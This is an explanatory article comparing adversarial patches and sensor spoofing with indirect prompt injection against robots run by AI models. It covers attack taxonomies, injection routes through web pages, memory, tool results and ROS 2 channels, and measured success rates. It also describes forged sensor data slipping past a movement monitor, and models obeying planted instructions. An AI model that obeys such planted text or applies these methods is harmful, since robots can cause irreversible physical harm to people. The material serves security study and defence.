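# Sensor-level attacks on embodied AI agents compared with digital prompt injection

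## What does a robot take in, and where can an attacker interfere?

An embodied agent is a robot, vehicle or drone that uses an AI model to perceive, plan or move. The model may interpret camera images, work out the steps of a task or control the joints directly. A factory arm that repeats a fixed program is a robot but not an embodied agent, because no learned model processes what it senses. An embodied agent's mistakes are physical actions, such as a wrong grasp, step or turn of the wheel, some of which can't be undone, whereas a chatbot's mistakes have no physical effect until someone acts on them.

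Outsiders can cause such mistakes in two broad ways. In a sensor-level attack, the attacker makes the raw observation misleading by putting a specially computed pattern in front of the camera or sending light, sound or electromagnetic energy into a sensor. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions where a language model will read them as information, and the model carries them out. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, that robots faced spoofed sensors and insecure communication links before they ran on language models. Language models added the risks of misread goals and poisoned context.

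Interference with a robot's inputs is an attack only if it is intentional. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same failure in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The robot may hit the same obstacle either way, but an attacker can try again.

### From a spoken request to a movement

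*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that tidies a kitchen it has never been in and fetches things on request. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, directs the robot. In one demonstration, a person who has forgotten their medicine asks the robot to get it and to throw out a spoiled carton on the way. The medicine is in a closed drawer, out of view.

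In a home such a request will often be speech. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a household robot that made breakfast after a spoken command in a model apartment in Wuhan; its maker has put a first batch of 100 into household testing. A speech recogniser can turn the sound into text for the planning model, as in the simulated robot that Dorzhiev (2026) built for security experiments in *RIPA*, or the planning model can take the audio directly. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a VLM for robots that accepts text, images, video and audio. When a model takes audio directly, there may be no transcript to check before planning starts.

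Visual input takes more preparation. HomeBody's robot first explores the room, collecting video, lidar scans and records of its own joint positions. The VLM uses this data to build a three-dimensional model of the kitchen. When someone asks for the medicine, the system searches stored images to find the right drawer, so an image captured during exploration can affect how the arm moves much later.

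The VLM then chooses a step and calls a skill, a ready-made routine with a target and a result: walk to a place, pick up an object, put it down, open a drawer, or take something out of a drawer. To open a drawer, the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backward. Control software turns each skill into motor commands. As the robot moves, its camera view changes, and the VLM receives a new image and a report of whether the skill worked. If a grasp failed, the VLM can revise the next step. Engineers use the term closed-loop operation for this cycle, in which each movement changes what the robot senses next.

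Middleware carries messages between these parts. Researchers usually use ROS 2, a framework in which programs publish data to named channels that other programs subscribe to. For example, a camera driver publishes images and a planner publishes commands. In the default setup, which Dorzhiev describes as still the common one, ROS 2 does not authenticate publishers, so any program on the same network can post to a channel.

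Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University, write the loop as a chain:

$$\text{inputs } (u, m_t, o_t) \to \text{scene } s_t \to \text{reasoning } h_t \to \text{plan } p_t \to \text{action } a_t \to \text{robot } r_{t+1} \to \text{surroundings } x_{t+1}$$

Here $u$ is the user's task, $m_t$ is the history, memory and retrieved documents at time $t$, and $o_t$ is the raw observation. The robot uses these to produce $s_t$, a structured account of the scene (the drawer is shut, the carton is on the island). It then produces $h_t$, the model's internal reasoning, followed by $p_t$, the plan, and $a_t$, an executable action such as a call to the drawer skill. The action leaves the robot in state $r_{t+1}$ and the kitchen in state $x_{t+1}$, and the next observation $o_{t+1}$ comes from the changed kitchen.

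Every arrow is a possible trust boundary, a point where information enters a part of the system that lets it do more. A sentence on a web page can't move anything by itself, but once it has shaped $p_t$, it can affect how an arm moves. The loop also lets errors grow, which is why Liu and colleagues reject the comparison with fooling a photo classifier. A disturbed image shifts the start of a movement, the movement shifts the camera, and the camera takes the next image from the wrong place.

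### A planner above a controller, or one model from image to movement

HomeBody uses a common design in which a VLM plans and separate software moves the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows another example, in which a VLM fetches a snack with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The VLM calls the robot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement, which developers declare as tools. It can also call Google Search, so text from strangers on the internet can reach a model that controls a robot in someone's home. This design helps defenders because the plan exists as text or as a structured call, which a separate program can inspect before the motors start.

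In the other, end-to-end design, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model it had trained to generate robot actions. *TANGO* (Shah, 2026) presents a recent example that walks a humanoid through cluttered rooms. It uses the view from the robot's own camera and a one-sentence instruction to predict actions for 29 joints, which a lower-level controller then executes. The model need not produce a readable plan along the way, so $s_t$, $h_t$ and $p_t$ in the chain above may not exist separately. An attacker who disturbs the image can therefore affect the joints without passing through any step that a text filter could examine.

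Many current systems combine a VLM with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which a VLM talks to people, plans and tracks progress, while a VLA produces the motor control. In the previous generation of that system, the planner passed each step to the VLA as an instruction in ordinary language (Google DeepMind, 2025). With that interface, if something in the room misleads the planner, the VLA cannot distinguish the resulting instruction from any other, because they all arrive in the same form.

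Where the model runs also affects where an attacker can interfere. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers fine-tune the company's robot models and run them through a hosted gateway. The robot sends observations and receives actions over a network, which gives an attacker a place to interfere besides the cameras and prompts. Google's line-up also includes a VLA that runs on the robot itself, for sites without a dependable connection.

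### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Security papers classify attackers by their access to the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and sometimes its training process. This is realistic when developers have released the model openly, because anyone can develop an attack on their own copy and then use it against the robot. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs.

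The middle label, grey-box, is less reliable. Gong and colleagues call an attacker grey-box if they can see some internal signals, such as the scores a model assigns to possible outputs, and black-box if they can only send queries through a programming interface. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses grey-box for partial access through such an interface. The two surveys therefore label the same attacker differently, so a claim that an attack "works in the grey-box setting" means little without the definition.

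Besides knowledge of the model, an attacker may need access to the robot's systems or surroundings. Liu and colleagues add a system-level attacker, who can reach ROS 2 channels, network links or passwords. They treat physical proximity as a separate dimension. Someone who sticks a note to a fridge may know nothing about the model but has to get into the kitchen, while someone who plants text on a web page can do so remotely.

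Experimenters usually report both attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the robot does what the attacker wanted, and task success rate, the share in which it completes its proper task. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a robot can fail at its task without doing what the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker wants a robot to put a person's medicine in the bin instead of delivering it. If, in 100 trials, the robot bins the medicine 30 times, delivers it 20 times and stalls or drops it 50 times, ASR is 30 per cent and task success is 20 per cent. If the robot stalled in every trial, both rates would be zero.

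An attack's measured success rate depends on how its goal is defined. In Dorzhiev's main experiment, an attack succeeds only if the robot drives to the attacker's zone instead of the user's, and a run that times out counts as a failed attack. Task success also needs a baseline, because 20 deliveries in 100 is a severe drop for a robot that normally completes 95 but close to normal for one that completes 25. For this reason, Liu and colleagues ask for the task success rate without an attack to be reported alongside the attack success rate (ASR). They would also count success in planning separately from success in physical execution.

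### Sorting attacks by the first boundary they break

Nearly every attack on a robot makes it move wrongly or not at all, so it is hard to tell from the outcome what went wrong. Knowing the name of the technique does not help much more. A "prompt injection" can arrive through a web page, a screen in the room or another robot, and each route requires a different fix.

Liu and colleagues sort by entry instead. They ask which boundary the attacker breaks first, meaning the earliest point at which the attacker acts directly on some representation in the system and makes it untrustworthy. Everything downstream counts as consequence. They write an attack as a tuple,

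$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle,$$

where $B_0$ is the first broken boundary, $M$ the mechanism, $P$ the path through later boundaries and $E$ the final effect. Take a note on the fridge that tells robots to empty the medicine drawer into the bin. $B_0$ is the meaningful content of the scene. $M$ is physical prompt injection, words placed in the scene that the robot reads correctly and wrongly obeys. $P$ runs through the encoding of the image, the plan and the skill call, and $E$ is medicine in the bin.

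The survey sorts 58 records of attacks, collected up to 15 August 2026, among twelve possible entry points. A record can count under several entry points, so the figures add up to more than 58. The kitchen examples here are illustrations.

| Entry point | In the kitchen | Attack records |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, model files, supply chain | a downloaded model with a hidden trigger | 16 |
| The user's task channel | a harmful request given as the task | 15 |
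| Context and memory | a web page or saved note that the planner retrieves | 2 |
| Meaningful content in the scene | a note on the fridge | 10 |
| Raw sensor signals | a computed pattern on a box, light sent into the lidar | 29 |
| Structured world state | a false entry for the drawer's position | 4 |
| Internal reasoning | interference aimed at the model's hidden representations | 12 |
| Goals and plans | a step swapped in the task plan | 17 |
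| Skill calls and actions | a changed target in a call to the picking skill | 29 |
| Middleware, network, cloud | a forged message on a ROS 2 channel | 6 |
| Other robots | a false report from a second robot | 4 |
| Execution and availability | a direct command that freezes the motors | 5 |

The numbers measure where researchers have looked, and Liu and colleagues warn that they don't show how often real robots are attacked. Only two records concern context and memory, which seems low given that robots now search the web and remember rooms. Coding the records also takes judgement, especially for VLAs, in which perception and action share one network. Still, sorting by origin has some support, because Gong and colleagues also assign each risk to the layer that introduces it. Their layers are wider, though, and one covers the robot's entire loop from perception to execution, so it can't separate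 a false reading from a true one that the robot misuses.

That separation is the one that matters for comparing sensor attacks with prompt injection. It yields three classes of attack, any of which can make the robot put the medicine in the bin.

In a *false observation*, the robot's record of the scene does not match the scene. For example, an attacker sticks a computed pattern on the medicine box, and the vision model classifies the box as a spoiled carton. The planner then does with the box what the user asked it to do with spoiled cartons. A filter for suspicious text would not detect this attack, because the user's instructions are unchanged and the pattern contains no text.

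In a *true observation given undue authority*, the record is accurate. The fridge note exists, the camera films it, and the model reads it correctly. The failure is that the robot lets the note change behaviour that a note should not have the authority to change. A better camera would not prevent this, because the robot already reads the note correctly.

In *digital text given undue authority*, the words reach the planner through a digital source and never appear in the room. The planner looks up how to store the medicine, retrieves a page with an instruction to dispose of it, and follows that instruction. The failure resembles the one with the note, but the attacker acts from a different position, and a defender can intercept the words at a different point.

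The survey separates printed patterns from written notes and groups the patterns with corrupted sensor signals, although a camera records a pattern as accurately as it records a note. A practical way to tell the two apart is to show the same photograph to a person. The person sees a medicine box with an odd sticker where the model detects a carton, but both read the same words in a note on the fridge.

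Jailbreaking, in which a user asks for something harmful in the ordinary way and tries to get the model to break its safety rules, belongs to none of the three classes. The user already has the authority to give orders, and the remaining question is whether the model should refuse.

### Why "physical or digital" is too coarse

An older, simpler scheme sorts attacks by medium. Xing and colleagues compare five ways of manipulating a robot's input and label each as physical or digital. They class sensor spoofing as physical and prompt injection as digital. The fridge note is hard to place in this scheme because it is a prompt injection written on paper. Two further cases show that sorting by medium can lead to the wrong fix.

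A spoken command at frequencies that people cannot hear, but that a microphone records as speech, is hard to classify. It is a physical attack that produces a false signal, since nobody in the room has said anything audible, but it also carries an instruction that looks like the user's own request. Xing and colleagues mention hidden voice commands under sensor spoofing, then list spoken commands again under command injection. The Wuhan survey is also inconsistent. Its quick rules are a list of questions, and the first "yes" determines the category. The question about the user's task channel comes before the one about altered audio, so applying the rules literally puts the inaudible command under the user's channel. But the survey's underlying principle is to classify an attack by the earliest representation it corrupts, which here is the microphone signal.

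The command is better classed as a false observation that contains an instruction. A microphone that rejected the signal would stop the attack, and limits on what voice commands can do would reduce the harm if the signal got through. If the attacker had spoken aloud, the microphone would have recorded a real event, and the only fault would have been that the robot obeyed a stranger.

In the other case, the attack is entirely digital but belongs with the false observations because of what goes wrong. In one of Dorzhiev's experiments, a rogue program publishes forged range data through ROS 2 without touching the lidar, and the robot's software turns the data into a description that the language model reads. Dorzhiev counts this as prompt injection in a broad sense, but the resulting text contains no commands. It describes obstacles that are not there, and the model reacts as it should to real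 ones. Searching the text for commands would miss the attack, but checking who published the data or comparing it with the camera might catch it.

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model file so that the robot behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. The trigger may well be a sticker, but it works only because of the earlier tampering, whereas a computed pattern exploits a weakness the model already had. Liu and colleagues therefore place backdoors at the supply chain, whatever the trigger is. They also place the defenses there, including records of where data came from, integrity checks on model files and searches for triggers. Good results on ordinary tasks don't show that a model is free of backdoors, because attackers take care to preserve that performance.

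## How does digital prompt injection reach a robot?

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, depending on who supplies the text. In direct injection, the person using the system writes instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model reads them while carrying out the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, uses the same two definitions and scores each form separately. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023).

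RoboPAIR, an early direct attack on robots, is a program that automatically searches for prompts that make a robot's language model do something unsafe. Liu and colleagues report that it worked on simulated and real robots. Its success rate was 100 per cent, though Dorzhiev notes that the sample size was only five. RoboPAIR is also a jailbreak, because the harmful request arrives through the channel where the robot expects its orders. Indirect injection gives influence to people who had none. For example, it could let someone who writes a web page about storing medicine tell the robot to empty the medicine drawer, as the kitchen's owner always could.

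### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Before each step, the robot's software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved material into one sequence. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token of its answer:

$$P(y_i \mid x_{\text{rules}},\ x_{\text{request}},\ x_{\text{data}},\ y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

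Here $y_i$ is the next token, and everything to the right of the bar can influence it, including $x_{\text{data}}$, the text of a stranger's web page. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the rules priority over the data. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, so nothing enforces it. A database program, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so the name never runs as a command, whatever it contains.

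Telling the model to ignore every instruction in its data would not work either. A robot asked to cook from the recipe on a packet has to follow instructions from the packet. It must follow the step about boiling water and ignore one about unlocking the front door, though both are phrased as commands. To tell them apart, the model has to infer what the user meant to delegate.

### Routes from a stranger's text to the planner

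The simplest route is a document, such as the page on storing medicine, whose text joins the user's request in the model's context. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) provides the closest measurement of this route. In its experiments, language models used documents containing planted instructions for industrial tasks such as customs classification, procurement and predictive maintenance. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1 per cent. Attacks meant to falsify the output succeeded most often, at 74 per cent for procurement and 97 per cent for predictive maintenance. The experiments did not involve robots, but a robot that services machines could take its jobs from a maintenance system of this kind. The false entry would then reach the robot as an ordinary work order, without any suspicious text for a filter to detect.

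Planted text can do harm for longer if it enters the robot's memory. An instruction on a web page usually stops having an effect once the page leaves the context. But if the robot saves a note about the page, it may retrieve that note in later tasks as its own experience. Liu and colleagues warn that automatic summaries and stored plans can entrench the planted material. A summary may also omit the source of the information, which is the only sign that a stranger wrote it. In one experiment they describe, attackers altered a few of the worked examples that a planner imitates. The planner then wrote faulty programs whenever certain words or sights appeared, although the attackers had not changed the model's parameters.

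Tool results, such as search results, calendar entries and reports that the drawer skill has finished, also enter the context as text. An attacker who can send the household a calendar invitation can therefore write part of the planner's input. The planner can't simply ignore tool results, because the robot would then keep pulling on a drawer after a tool had reported it jammed.

Robots that work together may exchange messages in ordinary language. A planner that has followed an injected instruction can pass it on in its own words, and another robot then receives it from a trusted partner. Liu and colleagues cite work in which an instruction placed in one robot's surroundings could spread to others in this way.

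OpenAI ran a related test on software agents without bodies. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't indicate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

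Middleware offers the most direct access. In the layered architecture that Feng and colleagues describe, ROS 2 channels connect the decision-making model to the system software beneath it. A rogue program on an unprotected network can send the planner a fake speech transcript or a false description of the room. It can also send a motor command without involving a language model.

### What has to happen after the model complies

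A model that accepts an injected instruction has so far produced only text. Liu and colleagues list three conditions for an attack through language: the model accepts the malicious aim, the planner turns it into a plan that serves that aim, and the robot can carry the plan out. An indirect attack also requires the robot to read the planted text in the first place. The chance of a movement is then a product:

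$$P(\text{movement}) = P(\text{read}) \cdot P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read}) \cdot P(\text{plan} \mid \text{obey}) \cdot P(\text{execute} \mid \text{plan})$$

If, to use invented numbers, the robot retrieves the planted page half the time, obeys it in 20 per cent of those cases, produces a usable plan in 80 per cent of the cases where it obeys, and executes half of those plans, the medicine ends up in the bin 4 per cent of the time. To execute the plan, the robot needs a skill for opening drawers, a bin within reach and a path that its collision checks allow. Liu and colleagues say many text-level attacks fail at this stage, and that counting every failure to refuse as a physical success overstates the danger. They point to POEX, an attack designed to produce plans that the robot's skills support.

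The later steps don't always protect the user, though. A planner that retries after a failed grasp will also retry when the goal is the attacker's. Feng and colleagues point out that a request without harmful language can still lead to hazardous movement. An order to move a box to the bin, for example, would pass most tests for harmful wording.

### How often current models obey

Published injection rates mostly measure how often a model follows injected instructions that are already in its input. Some of the lowest come from developers' own tests. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in its indirect-injection test, up from 96.23 per cent. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 reports lower scores for the models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in October: 97.13 per cent for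 GPT-6 Sol, on paid plans, and 95.80 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, on free ones. If the tests are comparable, Luna failed about twenty times as often as Astra.

Outside testers get higher attack success rates. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe a large contest of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

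Three academic-style tests measure the share of individual runs in which an attack worked. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers attacks that tamper with the user's task. This is close to what an attacker would want from a robot, such as having it carry out the requested errand with the wrong object. *INFUSE* (2026) compares models from several families, and *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) examines one framework for running software agents. Press reports from VentureBeat and The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) add results for long series of attempts against two earlier Claude models.

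| Test | Model or system | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | up to 15 | 8.5% |
| OpenAI, with Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 15 | 27.0% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 | per run | 11.1% to 23.2% |
| *INFUSE* | average across models | per run | 19.6% |
| *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* | DeepSeek Harness | per run | 5.6% |
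| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |

The number of attempts changes the result so much that a rate without it is hard to interpret. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

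For Opus 4.5, with $p$ at 4.7 per cent, the formula gives 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. For a robot, the attempts could be repeated visits to the same page, or one visit by each robot in a large fleet.

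Success also depends on how good the attacker is. In OpenAI's indirect-injection test on the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and human attackers in 13 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions against comparing models on results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, partly because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models. Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* reports rates of 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5-Nano.

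The definition of success also varies. Two ways of judging the DeepSeek Harness runs gave similar rates of full success, 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0 and 7.3 per cent. A robot that partially complied could leave a drawer open and medicine on the counter.

All the figures in the table, like most published injection rates, are for software agents. They don't apply directly to robots, because even one model's rate can change greatly with its setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface it had the high failure rate shown above.

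### RIPA, a test on a simulated robot

Dorzhiev's RIPA experiments, from June 2026, measure whether a robot moves. They use a small wheeled TurtleBot3 in a simulator, with ROS 2 as middleware. The robot's software reads the text on an object's label and sends it to a language model. The model chooses from a short list of actions, and ordinary code converts the choice into wheel speeds. If the model complies with an injected instruction, very little can keep the robot from moving, because the whole plan is a single action. An attack on a robot that had to find and open a drawer would have more chances to fail.

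Dorzhiev tried three kinds of injected text, each meant to send the robot to the wrong zone. One openly told the model to ignore its task, another imitated the layout of a system message, and the third imitated the markers that separate parts of a chat. Dorzhiev tested each kind 100 times on each of five models. Without an attack, all five models sent the robot to the correct zone every time.

| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation chat markers |
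|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The 70-billion-parameter model failed every time, while two much smaller models resisted the open override completely, so size alone didn't protect a model. But Dorzhiev tested only one model in each size class, and the models also differ in family and training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. The two models that resisted open overrides still obeyed the imitations. Dorzhiev suggests, but did not test, that their training taught them to reject typical override phrases. If he is right, they had learned to recognise the wording of an attack but not who may give orders.

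The hundred runs show how consistently one text works, but estimating how often attackers would succeed requires many different texts. Dorzhiev set the models to choose their most probable answer each time, and 12 of the 15 results are exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so repetition usually added little information. It did matter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose result with imitation chat markers was 100 per cent after five runs and 61 per cent after a hundred. Fifteen of those hundred runs timed out and counted as failed attacks. The attack succeeded in 72 per cent of the 85 runs that finished.

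In a second experiment, Dorzhiev converted the attack texts into synthetic speech, had a speech recogniser transcribe each recording once, and gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each transcript 30 times. The recogniser garbled the imitation chat markers almost completely, but the model still obeyed in 29 of 30 runs, and the remaining run timed out. The words alone were enough to make the model obey, so a filter that looked only for suspicious formatting would have missed the attack. The test is weak evidence about attacks played aloud in a real room, because each recording went straight into the recogniser.

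The third experiment used forged range data. The robot's software placed the resulting description of obstacles in the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the developer's rules. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model tested, reacted as the attacker intended in all 90 runs. It turned when the false data showed an obstacle ahead and stopped when the data showed obstacles on every side. It also stopped when the way ahead was clear but the other seven directions appeared blocked.

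Dorzhiev concedes that an attacker with this access could also post commands directly to the motors and "trivially seize control of the robot". He argues that forged readings are harder to detect. A monitor that approves only movements chosen by the model would not block the attack, and the logs would show a robot avoiding obstacles. The experiment also showed that the model, in this setup, did not check sensor data against anything else.

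Dorzhiev's argument holds for a robot whose operators have locked the motor channel and left the sensor channel open. In the setup he tested, both were open, so the forged readings gave the attacker stealth but no additional control. The 90 successes show how much the planner relied on its description of the room, not how often an outsider could take over a robot. The test also had no live lidar data that could contradict the forged readings. Authentication on ROS 2, which Dorzhiev recommends, would block the unauthorised program from both channels.

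Dorzhiev also built a filter for the text and speech routes, which stopped the attack patterns he already knew but missed some reworded ones. The obstacle description reached the system prompt without passing through the filter. In principle, an attacker could use light to deceive the lidar and put a similar false description there without access to the robot's network, but RIPA did not include such an attack.

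## How does a printed pattern mislead a robot's vision?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker computes to make a vision model err. The attacker prints it and puts it in the camera's view, perhaps as a sticker, a poster, or a texture that covers a whole surface, such as the design on a tablecloth. The camera records the pattern accurately, but the model misinterprets it, as with the sticker on the medicine box.

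Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), with a printed sticker that made an image classifier report a toaster when the sticker lay next to a banana. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier then classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. Those attacks only had to produce a wrong label. A patch used against a robot has to keep working as the robot moves and its view changes.

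### Why a small pattern can outweigh the rest of the picture

A vision model converts an image into features, which are numbers recording how strongly each part of the image matches something the model learned in training. Ordinary objects rarely produce extreme values. An attacker with a copy of the model can look for a pattern that does, so that a small area of the picture has more influence on the output than everything around it. For a robot, the attacker's goal in general form is

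$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \ \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\,S(p, v)\,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the pattern and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of patterns the attacker could print within a size limit. A view $v$ combines the camera angle, the lighting, the arrangement of objects and the instruction. $S(p,v)$ is 1 if the robot completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants the lowest average success over many views, because a pattern that worked from only one angle would fail as soon as something moved.

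Many patches against VLAs seem to interfere with the model's ability to locate its own arm, which can make it reach the wrong way even if it recognises every object. Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, noticed that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. They suspect that a model trained on one robot, seen from a few camera positions, comes to depend on that robot's appearance. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness by making the model mistake the patch for the arm and lose track of the real one. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports the same two effects inside a model even when the attack targeted only the robot's movements: robot-like features appeared at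 the patch, and those at the real arm weakened.

Abstract patches that look nothing like a robot can also work. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made patches that disturb the model's features in general and draw its attention away from the objects it needs.

### Total failure in simulation

Taowen Wang's group attacked OpenVLA, an openly available VLA that outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The model picks each position and rotation value from 256 options. Shifting a value to a neighbouring option hardly changes the movement, so the attackers had to cause large errors, whereas an attack on a classifier can succeed by causing any wrong label.

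The patches were tested in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, with each task run 50 times. OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of trials without a patch and 28.3 per cent with a patch of random noise. With the strongest computed patch, it failed every trial in all four suites.

Random noise may be too weak a comparison for adversarial patches. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) put a harmless, natural-looking picture in the same simulated scenes, and OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent. Some of the failures in patch experiments may therefore come from having anything unfamiliar in view.

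The 2024 attack also assumed that the attacker could use images from the whole task to compute the patch. Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues allowed only the opening frames in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), after which the pattern had to stay fixed. Their patch made OpenVLA fail 81.0 per cent of trials on average with 30 frames, and 58.7 per cent with ten. The method that had reached 100 per cent in the earlier study caused failures in only 55 to 64 per cent of trials with 30 frames, depending on the suite.

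### How an error grows in a closed loop

A patch doesn't have to cause a large error at once, because each wrong movement can spoil the next view. In an invented example, a patch pushes a robot's hand 1 mm off course at every step, and the error already present grows by a tenth. If $e_t$ is the error in millimetres after $t$ steps, then

$$e_{t+1} = 1.1\,e_t + 1, \quad e_0 = 0, \qquad e_{20} = \frac{1.1^{20}-1}{0.1} \approx 57.$$

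Without the growth, the error after 20 steps would be 20 mm. A gripper that could tolerate 30 mm of error would miss from step 15 onwards if the error grew, but could still grasp the object at step 20 if the error stayed steady at each step. Feedback can also help. If the robot corrected a tenth of its existing error at each step, the factor would be 0.9 instead of 1.1, and the error would never reach 10 mm.

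Xiaofei Wang's group report that in the Spatial suite, where movements are short and tightly constrained, the robot could correct small deviations before they mattered, but 73.8 per cent of trials still failed. In the Long suite, deviations built up, often until time ran out, and 86.6 per cent failed. The difference is only weak evidence that deviations grow over time, because the long tasks are harder even without a patch. In Taowen Wang's tests, OpenVLA with no patch failed 46.3 per cent of the Long tasks and 15.3 per cent of the Spatial ones. Some errors were also large from the start. In most Long cases, the patch turned the planned direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame where it appeared.

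### Does a patch work on a model the attacker doesn't have?

Most of these attacks are white-box. Xiaofei Wang's group call theirs grey-box, but it still uses internal information, including the model's attention patterns. An attacker without access to the robot's model can compute a patch on a public model and hope that it transfers. Lu and colleagues designed their patch to transfer. They computed it on OpenVLA, then tested it on OpenVLA-oft, a relative with improved fine-tuning, and on π0, a Physical Intelligence model with a different architecture and training data. The table shows task success in simulation.

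| Model under attack | No patch | Patch computed from simulated images | Patch computed from real-world images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA itself | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft, one version for all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, a separate version for each suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patch nearly disabled one closely related model but lowered π0's performance by only six to nine percentage points. Companies often adapt public models to their own robots, so the results for related models matter in practice. They provide little evidence about how the patch would affect a robot whose developer trained its model separately.

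In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread when they ran one patch method against three models. Failure rates were 100 per cent for OpenVLA, 54.7 per cent for SpatialVLA and 24.8 per cent for π0-fast, a variant of π0. They suggest that the way π0-fast encodes movements makes it more robust. Han and colleagues later cast doubt on that by showing that π0-fast does not resist all patches. With a method that needs only the model's predicted movements, they reached a failure rate of 100 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for a harmless picture.

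The method can also make patches that look like ordinary pictures, so people in the room may not notice anything odd. Each patch takes about 200,000 queries to make at the default setting, which is feasible for someone with unrestricted access to the model but much harder for someone who can only watch a robot work.

### Results on real arms

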